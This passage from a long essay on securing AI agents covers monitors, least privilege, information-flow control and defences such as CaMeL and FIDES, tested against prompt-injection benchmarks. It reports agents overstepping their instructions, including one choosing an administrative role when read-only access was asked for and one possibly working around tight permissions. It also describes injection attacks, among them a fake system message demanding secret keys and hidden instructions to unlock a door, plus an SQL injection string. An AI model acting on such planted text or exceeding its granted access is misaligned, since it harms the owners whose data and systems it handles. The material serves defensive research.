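2. Before the task begins, the system selects rules that allow, forbid or set conditions on these actions, and the user confirms them.
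3. A browser extension intercepts every request and applies the rules.

Even a simple rule takes some work to enforce. If the agent may spend at most $50 on Amazon, the extension has to read the total from the checkout page, because the order request doesn't contain it. The agent could still place two orders of $49, so the extension also has to count orders. And if the agent changes a quantity and orders immediately, the page may still show the old total, so the system has to delay the agent until the page updates.

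Meng and colleagues report that the system blocked the attacks in WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents, and increased response times by 7 to 15 percent. The system relies on websites to publish accurate lists, and a missing or wrong entry leaves the agent with no added protection there. It also doesn't track whether an attacker's text led to a permitted request.

For the shop's maintenance agent, the cloud provider's programming interface could serve the same purpose. Every request to create or delete a server or disk passes through it, whether the agent uses a shell or a web page. The provider could refuse to delete any disk marked "production", which would work only if the marks are correct and the agent can't change them. Deleting rows in the database doesn't go through this interface, so the database would need its own check. The owner or someone else would still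 have to translate "don't lose our data" into such rules.

### A language model as judge

Another language model can interpret both the command and the rule, so asking it whether an action is harmful seems to close the semantic gap, but such a monitor does not meet Anderson's third condition. To prove a monitor correct, engineers need a precise statement of which actions it should allow in which circumstances. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a model asked to block harmful actions has no such specification. In their earlier report, they add that if a monitor is right 99 percent of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1 percent.

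*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) takes the opposite approach, with a monitor that applies explicit logical rules. For example, the monitor can block an e-mail if the recorded facts imply that the message contains a secret and that untrusted material influenced it. Its decisions follow exactly from the rules and the facts, but somebody has to supply both, including which data count as secret.

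Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the tools. This prevents the agent from justifying its actions to the judge, and prevents text on a malicious web page from reaching the judge directly. In tests, the judge wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had taken a dangerous action that went beyond its instructions.

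In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Written rules would have the same problem, because the user never said where the permission ended.

OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its agent Codex. Among invented cases, it wrongly approved about 10 percent of those in which an agent overstepped its task and under 1 percent of those involving three kinds of prompt injection. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues write in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that they don't expect such systems to provide deterministic guarantees.

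Such judges can nevertheless catch mistakes that a list of forbidden commands might not cover. At Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data chose a role with full administrative control. Anthropic says the classifier detected the mismatch between the request and the role. Learned judges are therefore a useful addition to fixed rules, but a poor replacement for a rule that must never fail.

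### The person who approves

Many agents ask a person before they run a risky command, which makes the person part of the monitor. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved about 93 percent of these requests, and it later reported 97 percent. A high approval rate doesn't mean users are careless, because most commands are harmless. For comparison, OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves around 99 percent of the actions it checks.

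Anthropic tested this more directly in an experiment where 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent on a coding task. At one point, it replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the classifier the default. Neither concern explains the drop in refusals over a session as easily.

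The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the operator to check that the automation works. But people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens, and operators who no longer do a job gradually lose the skill to judge it. If the computer also decides faster than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether the result looks plausible. The owner of the bicycle shop has never administered a server, so from the start they can judge only whether the result looks plausible.

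People also switch the check off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission requests disabled. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. If users find a monitor annoying enough to disable, it no longer meets Anderson's second condition, that it check every action.

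Companies have therefore tried to ask for permission less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported in 2025 that a sandbox, which limits the files and networks an agent can reach, cut permission requests by 84 percent in internal use. Most actions inside the sandbox need no approval because they can do little damage as long as the sandbox works. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops to ask a person about 200 times less often when the automatic reviewer handles requests to act outside its sandbox. In one illustrative set of 10,000 actions, the reviewer received 720 and refused 7, and 3 of those refusals led Codex to ask the user.

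What the agent asks may matter as much as how often it asks. Claude Code's users rejected 3 percent of requests to run single commands but 39 percent of proposed plans. Some of that difference must be because plans need changes more often, but a plan also gives people something they can understand and disagree with. The shop's owner can't usefully judge the hundreds of shell commands in a database migration, but could decide whether to delete the old database after seeing how many orders the old and new databases each contain.

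## Granting only the privileges a task needs

A monitor that checks every action gives no protection if its policy allows them all. The classic rule for writing a policy is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this rule, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Zhang and colleagues also apply the rule to time, so a component given an extra right for one action loses it as soon as the action is over.

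Saltzer and Schroeder had both worked on Multics, a system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that let many people use one computer at once. Users of such systems ran each other's programs and kept their files on the same disks, so one person's bug could destroy another's work. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended least privilege mainly to limit damage from accidents and errors, and compared it to the military rule that people learn only what they need to know.

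A program limited to the permissions its task needs can do no more damage than those permissions allow, however badly it behaves. This holds only if the monitor that enforces the permissions works and somebody knows which ones the program needs.

### The access matrix

In 1971 Butler Lampson described permissions as a table, now called the access matrix. It has a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. For the bicycle shop, part of it might be:

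| | Order database | Server settings | Mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | read, change, delete | read, change | read, send |
| Maintenance agent | read | read, change | read |
| Accountant | read | none | none |

An access list stores one column of this table with the resource. The order database, for example, has a list of everyone who may use it, which makes it easy to find out who can delete the orders. Multics protected its files this way. A capability system instead stores each row with the program, as unforgeable tokens that each name a resource and carry the right to use it. This makes it easy to find out everything the agent can do.

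The table changes as people share files and create accounts. In 1976, Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman asked whether a computer could predict, from a table and the commands that may change it, whether a user could ever gain a particular right, such as the accountant gaining the right to delete orders. They proved that no algorithm can do this for every system. A table that can grow without limit can simulate any computer program, using the rights in its cells as memory. The commands can be arranged so that the forbidden right appears exactly when the program stops, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will stop.

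Restricted systems are easier to check. If no command can create new users or resources, only finitely many permission tables are possible, and a computer could in principle examine them all. An agent that starts sub-agents and hands them permissions doesn't meet that restriction. *Authority Is Not a String*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, describes a different restriction, in which a program fixes a ceiling on permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any project file or tool output. Sub-agents can derive permissions only from that ceiling, so no right outside it can appear, however many sub-agents the agent starts.

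### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse a right that it needs. Norm Hardy gave the standard example in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers:

1. Tymshare let its compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there.
2. The same directory held the company's billing records.
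3. Users could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output.
4. One user gave it the name of the billing file, which the user had no right to change.
5. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file. It could, so the system allowed the request.
6. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler was a deputy for both the company and the user, and its request to open a file didn't specify which of them it was acting for. Its programmers could have added a list of forbidden file names, but they would have had to think of every file that needed protection.

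Capabilities prevent the problem because each request includes the right to access the file. The user has to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and can't give it one for the billing file because the user doesn't have one. The compiler uses its own capability only for the statistics.

An agent that acts with its owner's full rights can let other people misuse them. Suppose a bicycle shop's agent reads the shop's e-mail and has access to its customer table. A stranger who writes to the shop can't access the table, but the agent might follow an instruction in the e-mail to send it somewhere. The database's access controls would allow the request because it comes from an authorised account. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that, by default, the agent frameworks it audited control which tools an agent has but don't check whether a particular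 call is authorised.

Giving the agent a capability for everything the owner can do wouldn't protect against a stranger's instructions, because the stranger supplies only words and the agent already holds the capability to act on them. The agent has to start with only the capabilities that the owner's request requires.

Agents can misuse one another in the same way. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a search agent from an outside supplier that had no access to a smart lock. It had hidden instructions to ask the lock's agent to open the front door before every search, and the lock's agent opened it. The researchers also triggered this attack through a search agent with no hidden instructions, by planting instructions in the text it retrieved.

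### When nobody knows the needs in advance

Hardy's compiler had predictable needs, which were to read a program, write a translation and record some statistics. Least privilege assumes that somebody can list a program's needs before it runs, which is usually possible because its author wrote it for a purpose.

An agent's needs depend on the request. In the example from Christodorescu and colleagues of a comment followed by a summary, the agent works on issue 745 in GitLab, a website where programmers share code and discuss problems, and needs these permissions:

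| Request | Open and read issue 745 | Write a comment on it | Anything else in the user's GitLab session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment on issue 745 | yes | yes | no |
| Summarise issue 745 | yes | no | no |

By the time of the second request, the agent's prompt contains the text of the issue, some of which a stranger may have written. If a model reads the whole prompt to choose the new permissions, the stranger's text can influence the choice. Starting a new conversation would prevent this, but the agent would lose its memory of the earlier one. Leaving the permissions unchanged is convenient, but the agent then keeps a write permission it no longer needs. A monitor could correctly approve every later comment because the old permission still allows it. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore distinguishes the authorisation of single calls from least privilege over a permission's lifetime.

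Sometimes the agent should gain permissions. If issue 745 depends on another issue, a good summary may have to cover both, so the agent would need access to the second. But the agent learns about the dependency from the same text that might contain an attack. Christodorescu and colleagues therefore want policy languages precise enough for a program to calculate how a new rule changes the agent's overall rights.

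### Permissions chosen by hand

According to Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, companies usually give an agent a fixed set of credentials covering every task its role might involve. Personal assistants mostly rely on OAuth, a protocol that lets an app use someone's account without learning the password. The user approves one or more scopes, which are ready-made bundles of permissions.

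OAuth scopes are coarse. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope covers a kind of operation, such as starting a bank transfer, rather than the particular transfer the user wants. *OAuthHub* (2026) found the same problem in ordinary apps, some of which had to fetch more data from Google than they needed and filter it themselves.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists finer levels at which engineers can limit an agent. When the bicycle shop's agent handles a refund, they can decide whether it has a refund tool, whether the current step requires it, and which order and amount it may use. They can also limit how much of the customer's record the agent receives and what it passes to a sub-agent. *Beyond OAuth* proposes granting permissions only for the exact operations a request implies. In its benchmark, its system allowed every legitimate task and blocked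 every attacker's call, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that it may be unclear which operations a request implies.

### Calculating the smallest set of scopes

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, keep the existing scopes and calculate which ones a task requires. The agent submits its planned tool calls, and an ordinary program chooses scopes. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the program grants scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *c*ᵥ be the number of different calls the scope allows. The program minimises

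∑ *c*ᵥ·*x*ᵥ,

on condition that at least one granted scope allows each planned call. The user then approves any scopes the agent doesn't already have, and a monitor checks every call against them.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call doesn't always minimize the total number of calls an agent can make. Suppose the shop's agent has to read an order and issue a refund. The narrowest scope for reading allows 5 calls and the narrowest for refunds allows 6 others, for a total of 11. A single support scope that covers both tasks and allows only 8 calls would be the better choice. Google Calendar has 37 possible calls, and 24 of them are available under more than one scope.

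Zhu and colleagues also applied the calculation to the connectors through which ChatGPT and Claude use other services. Six connectors requested more than their advertised functions required:

| Connector | Calls allowed by the requested scopes | Calls allowed by the smallest sufficient scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
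| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, could change and delete e-mails although its interface offered only reading.

In another test, Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes for invented tasks in ten real applications. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest sufficient set 70 to 83 percent of the time, and two open models did so 20 to 34 percent of the time. The stronger models' mistakes were mostly excess permissions. With two Microsoft Outlook services, however, they often chose too few permissions for the agent to finish tasks with several calls. Newer models may well do better, but the calculation is simple enough to do without a language model, and it added only 1 to 6 percent to the running time.

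Which scope is smallest depends on how the program measures size. A scope that permits one call that deletes everything counts as smaller than a scope that permits ten harmless calls, unless somebody assigns the calls different weights. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) also examines whether a single smallest set exists. To find a delivery address, the shop's agent might need access to either all orders or all customer records. Neither set includes the other, and the number of calls doesn't show which is more sensitive.

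Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks the system stops. The system can't stop an attack that uses only calls within an approved scope. For example, if the agent is allowed to send Slack messages, an attacker can change who receives them.

### Policies drafted by a language model

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write rules about individual calls and their inputs. A rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. Because few users would write such rules for every task, a language model drafts them:

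1. The model reads the user's request and the list of tools, before any outside text arrives, and writes the first policy.
2. After a tool call that might provide relevant information, the model may propose a new policy.
3. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't.
4. If it doesn't, the system applies the new policy automatically. If it does, the change requires approval.

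An automatic policy change can't allow any new calls. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, every automatic change from *P* to *P*′ satisfies *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). A model manipulated by an attacker can therefore propose more rights but can't grant them. In the GitLab example, the change from commenting to summarising needs no approval because it only removes a right, but the reverse change would need approval because it adds one.

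Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle e-mail, banking, travel and Slack while attackers plant instructions in the content the agents read. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, attacks succeeded 39.9 percent of the time without protection and 1.0 percent with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without the protection. A cruder defence that removed whole tools, regardless of their inputs, left more legitimate tasks unfinished and stopped fewer attacks.

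The experimenters approved every expansion automatically in these tests to imitate a careless user. The results therefore depend largely on how well the model drafts policies, and the solver's guarantee contributed little. Without any later changes, the first policy reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of policy changes were expansions, so a task with 50 changes would need about three approval requests.

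The solver can't determine whether a narrower policy is correct. Suppose the shop's agent may refund any account, and a forged e-mail gives a false account number for a customer. A new rule that allows refunds only to the false account is narrower than the old one, so the system applies it without asking for approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that handwritten rules are also error-prone, and that Progent doesn't address attacks that change only what the agent tells its user.

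### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets general rules that programs must follow and can't change. Ji and colleagues' SEAgent bases such rules on labels instead of individual tasks. Each tool has labels for properties such as how sensitive its actions are and whether its output is trustworthy. One rule blocks sensitive changes after the agent has received unverified outside material. Another stops an unverified agent from reaching a sensitive tool through other agents. In a case study, the second rule kept a front door from being unlocked.

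With SEAgent, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or on another benchmark, InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, 39 percent had succeeded without protection. Ji and colleagues measured the cost on a third benchmark, API-Bank, by the percentage of tool calls that were correct. They first combined each conversation into a single request, then repeated the test with the original conversations and SEAgent's memory component:

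| Tools in the task | Single request, no protection | Single request, SEAgent | Conversation, no protection | Conversation, SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 77.8 |
| 2 | 79.3 | 71.3 | 74.4 | 50.0 |
| 3 or more | 63.4 | 67.9 | 66.7 | 77.8 |

The average loss in conversations was about 5 points, which Ji and colleagues call modest, but the loss on two-tool tasks was 24 points. It is unclear how much of that larger loss came from overly tight permissions. In the single-request test, the rules wrongly blocked only two tasks, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia, and neither was a two-tool task. Ji and colleagues didn't count wrongly blocked tasks in conversations, and the memory component may have left out information the agent needed. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that separates tools from each other, wrongly flagged 18 percent of two-tool tasks, and only 37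 percent of its calls on them were correct.

A rule that bars an agent from making sensitive changes after it reads outside material could also stop the shop's agent from restarting a failed payment service, because the agent reads alerts in the same mailbox as strangers' messages. The owner could send alerts through a separate, trusted channel, which would be safer than marking the whole mailbox as trusted.

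### Add-ons with the agent's full rights

Limits on tool calls don't constrain software that can act without making any. OpenClaw, a popular agent that runs continuously on its user's computer, accepts two kinds of add-on: skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, and plugins, which are programs that run inside the agent's central process. Both receive all the agent's privileges when they load.

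Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, ran 406 attacks on OpenClaw and two related platforms, with five models on each. They planted recognisable passwords and keys in the agent's files and checked whether these leaked. On OpenClaw and NemoClaw, malicious plugins succeeded every time with every model, because a plugin's code runs without going through the model. NemoClaw runs tools in a separate process, but this doesn't stop malicious plugins because they run inside the central process.

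On the third platform, SeClaw, malicious plugins never succeeded because SeClaw doesn't load plugins that come with skills. Its users therefore also lose the benefits of useful ones. Giving each plugin its own permissions would be less drastic. SeClaw does this for skills, and attacks hidden in a skill's instructions succeeded 28 percentage points less often there than on OpenClaw. In OpenClaw, a skill's list of "allowed tools" only names the tools that may run without asking and doesn't prevent the use of others.

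### Least autonomy

Two agents with modest permissions can have too much power together. Suppose one of the shop's agents may read the customer table only if a second agent approves, and the second agent decides from notes that the first one writes. Each agent has only the permissions its job requires, yet the first can get to read the table by writing misleading notes.

For such cases, *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes least autonomy, a principle that limits what an agent can access, as least privilege does, and also limits the decisions through which agents can extend each other's access. The theory treats one agent as able to influence another if the two can exchange messages, or if one can write something that the other reads. It then treats each agent as having direct access to everything it could reach through a chain of such influences. This may overstate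 the danger, but it gives a computable answer to a question similar to the one Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved unanswerable in general.

To decide which influences matter, Parisel measures how far apart two resources are in the company's structure. If the smallest unit that contains both is *D* levels below the top, their distance is

*F* · 2^−(2*D*+1),

where *F* is between 1 and 2 and grows with sensitivity. Two highly sensitive resources in different departments of the same division (*D* = 1, *F* = 1.75) are 0.22 apart, while two in the same team (*D* = 3) are only 0.014 apart. The company sets a threshold and has to approve every influence that spans at least that distance. It also limits the distance between resources that one agent can reach, and forbids arrangements like the one with the misleading notes when the influence meets the threshold.

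Parisel illustrates the theory with an invented company and reports no experiment. The distance measures reach across an organisation, not the harm an action can do. Reading a database and deleting it involve the same resource, so the distance between them is zero. In a twelve-person shop with one database, the dangerous decision is often whether to delete it, and the owner can reserve that decision for a person.

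### Whether tight permissions defeat the purpose

People use general agents because they don't know in advance what a job will involve. The shop's owner, for example, wouldn't need an agent if they could list the commands that would make the website fast again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the flexibility of these agents tempts developers to give them broad tools and credentials at the start.

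Progent's results suggest that the conflict is often smaller than it looks, since a policy drafted from the request alone stopped most attacks without causing many tasks to fail. But Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to requests with clearly defined goals, and "the shop is slow" doesn't define a clear goal. In MiniScope's simulation, Gmail users whose habits ranged from permissive to very cautious had to confirm permissions for 18 to 60 percent of requests. Confirming that often could make real users as inattentive as Anthropic's testers became.

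An agent can handle many kinds of tasks without holding every permission at once. The shop's agent could investigate with permission to read logs and measurements, find that a missing index is slowing the database, and ask for permission to add only that index. Over a year it might use dozens of permissions, each for an hour. Asking works less well when the payment service fails while the owner is asleep, so the owner could allow a few reversible repairs in advance, such as restarting that service.

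Tight permissions can also prompt an agent to look for a way around them, as may have happened at PocketOS, so the agent must not have access to any stronger credential. Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however cleverly it reasons, but the agent could still get a token from a file it can read.

Industry guidance mostly favours giving agents few permissions at first. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, recommended in 2026 that they begin with minimal scopes and request more when necessary. Microsoft (2026) warns that an agent without its own managed identity and least-privilege roles may access or change data beyond its intended permissions. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends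 credentials that expire automatically and limits that tighten around sensitive data or risky operations.

AWS also lists common mistakes, including giving an agent access to every available tool and relying on the agent's own judgement about whether a call is appropriate. Another mistake is failing to pass the user's identity along with a tool call, so that every request runs with the agent's rights. A service that receives such a request has the same problem as Tymshare's operating system, because it can't determine whose authority the agent is using.

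## Keeping untrusted data from giving instructions

Permissions determine which resources an agent may use, but not what it may do with the data it gets from them. If the bicycle shop's agent may read the customer table and send e-mail, a monitor that checks each action separately will approve both, even though the agent could combine them to e-mail the whole table to a stranger.

Information-flow control labels data by source or secrecy and restricts where labelled data may go and what it may influence. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives an example in which an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub may read a project's files and post public comments. An attacker files a bug report that ends with a fake system message containing instructions to read a file of secret keys and post its contents as a reply. Microsoft's software lets the agent read the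 file but labels the contents private. It then blocks the comment because private data may not go into a public place.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

Dorothy Denning gave the idea a mathematical form in 1976. Every piece of data has a label, the labels are ordered, and data may flow from a lower label to a higher one but not back. With two levels, public and secret, the shop may copy its opening hours into the payroll file, but it may not copy salaries to its website. Denning required the ordering to be a lattice, which guarantees that any two labels have a least upper bound, written ⊔. If a program computes *z* from *x* and *y*, then

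label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*),

so a text that combines opening hours with salaries is secret. Labels can also list who may read the data. If the owner and the buyer may read the supplier's prices, and the owner and the accountant may read the payroll, only the owner may read a summary of both.

Secrecy labels don't stop a stranger's e-mail from changing the stock figures. In 1977, Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation described similar rules for protecting integrity. With two levels, trusted data may flow anywhere, but untrusted data may not flow into trusted places, and a mixture of the two is untrusted. A strict version forbids trusted programs from reading untrusted data. Under the milder "low-watermark" rule, a trusted program may read a stranger's e-mail but then becomes untrusted, so it can no longer change the stock figures.

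Such rules restrict reading and writing, but they don't define what it means for no information to leak. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced a definition in 1982 called noninterference. SRI explains that one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first part does can affect what the second later observes. In a system with two levels, secret and public, changing the secret data must never change the public output. Suppose the agent reads a secret file that says whether the shop will close, and announces a clearance sale only if it will. This violates noninterference because the announcement depends on the secret, even though the agent copied nothing from the file.

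### How computers separate code from data

In one classic attack, an intruder sends a program more input than it has room for. The excess overwrites other parts of memory, and the intruder gets the processor to run it as machine code. Modern processors can mark a region of memory as non-executable. Operating systems use this to make memory writable or executable but not both, so an intruder who writes code into memory can't run it there.

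Databases had a similar problem. Suppose the shop's website looks up orders by inserting whatever the customer types into this query:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '…'`

If a website inserts a customer's name directly into a database query, a customer who types `x' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everybody's orders. A prepared query prevents this. The website first sends the query with a placeholder for the name, and the database fixes the query's structure. The website then sends the customer's text separately, and the database treats all of it as a name.

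A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, with no separate placeholder for data. Developers can mark where outside text begins and ends, but the model has to learn not to follow instructions between the marks. Christodorescu and colleagues compare relying on this to relying on memory protection in which marking a region non-executable works only some of the time.

The comparison with database injection is imperfect. A query language's grammar determines exactly which characters are code, but no grammar determines whether "please use our new address" in an e-mail is information, a request or an attack. The shop also never wants a customer's name to change a query, but it often wants its agent to act on what the agent reads.

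### Twenty messages, one from a stranger

Labels can prevent the shop's agent from restarting a failed payment service, as SEAgent's rule about outside material could. If the agent reads twenty messages, nineteen from the shop's own monitoring system and one from a stranger, any of them could have influenced its decision to restart the service. The only safe label for that decision is therefore the least upper bound of the twenty messages' labels, which is untrusted. The system then blocks the restart and every other important action for the rest of the conversation.

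A batch of messages often includes one from an outsider, even when outsiders write few of the messages. If each message independently has a 5 percent chance of coming from an outsider, a batch of twenty has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one such message.

Security researchers call this spread "label creep". Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it for teams of agents, without running any language model. In most of their simulations, a task had 20 tool calls, some of which introduced a secret label. Fewer calls took place under a secret label when the calls were divided among more agents, or when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. Direct links between agents also helped, because an agent that passes on a message picks up its label. But someone has to monitor those links,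 and linking every agent to every other takes 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20. Even the best network for each task didn't stop the spread, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

Another approach is to work out which inputs mattered. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds the messages that influenced a model's response, then reruns the model on those alone. If the shop's agent still chose the restart after reading only the alert, the choice could count as trusted. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into each tool call. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9 percent. Because it can miss a real influence, it gives only statistical assurance.

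### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, limits the spread by keeping outside text away from the model that makes the plan. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate it with a task in which the agent has to find Bob's e-mail address in a chat channel and send Bob a message about a meeting:

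1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program reads the channel, extracts the address and sends the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the channel's messages to a second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools and returns only the address.
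4. The interpreter stores the address with a label that records where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from the address inherits the label.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

An attacker who writes "delete all files" in the channel achieves nothing, because the plan contains no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. But if the attacker writes that Bob has a new address, the plan would run as intended and send the message to the attacker. A policy that accepts only addresses from trusted sources would prevent this, but it would also block the message even when the address in the channel is genuine.

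CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. Their system translates the program into a finite set of states and examines every path through them, for example to make sure that none disconnects a computer from the network without approval. If one does, the planning model receives that path as feedback and can rewrite the program. The translation simplifies loops, so the check may reject some safe programs.

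### FIDES

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed FIDES to let the model choose its next step after each result, as ordinary agents do. Suppose a user asks it to read three e-mails and add a meeting to the calendar if one of them requests it:

1. The agent fetches the e-mails. Because their text is untrusted, FIDES stores it in variables and gives the model only the variables' names, so the conversation remains trusted.
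2. The model asks a quarantined model whether any e-mail requests a meeting, and restricts the answer to yes or no.
3. The model reads the answer. A policy may allow further actions on the basis of one such answer, because it is too short to contain an instruction.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into another variable. The main model passes this to the calendar tool without reading it.
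5. Before each important call, FIDES checks that the decision to make it came from a trusted conversation. For tools that send data out, it can check whether every recipient may read the data.

The model can also open a variable and read the whole text, but the conversation then becomes untrusted. Even a yes-or-no answer gives an attacker some influence, since a fake meeting request can put a fake meeting in the calendar. Twenty such answers can distinguish more than a million cases, so a careful policy would also limit how many of them the agent may use.

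FIDES guarantees less than noninterference. It tracks where secret data goes but not what someone could infer from the agent's choice of tool calls, as with the clearance sale. Its guarantee also excludes timing and other covert channels. Costa and colleagues accept these limits because full noninterference would essentially forbid the agent from writing anything public once it had read a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a form of noninterference that also covers the choice of tool calls. This guarantee is probabilistic because language models' outputs are random.

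### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the older model GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no protection | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES with policies | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

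Under attack, the unprotected agent carried out 152 injected tasks, and the two protected agents carried out none. The researchers arrived at these counts after manually reviewing the results and discounting some attacks that the benchmark had scored as successful. Some of the discounted attacks had changed an agent's text without changing its actions or leaking secrets, which could still matter to a user who relies on the text. The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used. In Microsoft's released version, data from any tool that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public.

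Agents with better models can complete more tasks under security policies. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed on average 16 percent more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object to comparing protected agents with unprotected ones, because real agents without such protection usually ask a person before important actions. Their system, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. Using o3-mini, with nobody available to give approval, Prudentia completed 59 percent of AgentDojo tasks, FIDES completed 50 percent, and an ordinary agent that had to ask before every important action completed 24 percent. By this measure, labels make an agent more useful because it has to ask less often.

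Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) apply the low-watermark rule in *Language-Based Agent Control*. Their system, ELBA, makes the model write programs in Haskell, a language whose type checker can reject forbidden kinds of action before a program runs. An agent that needs to read outside text starts a sub-agent to do so. Unlike the quarantined model in CaMeL, which has no tools, the sub-agent keeps its tools, but its privileges drop to the level of what it reads.

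Both systems were tested on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. Without policies, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. The systems used different policies, so some of ELBA's advantage may come from its policies rather than its design. ELBA also took about three times as long as CaMeL.

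None of the benchmark's attacks succeeded against these models, even without policies, but Zhou and colleagues argue that policies are still worthwhile because attacks keep improving. They mention that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. To test the worst case, they forced every sub-agent that read an injected instruction to carry it out. Without policies, 16–42 percent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none of the 2,940 attacks did, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 67–76 percent to 40–48 percent.

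### Steering a fixed plan

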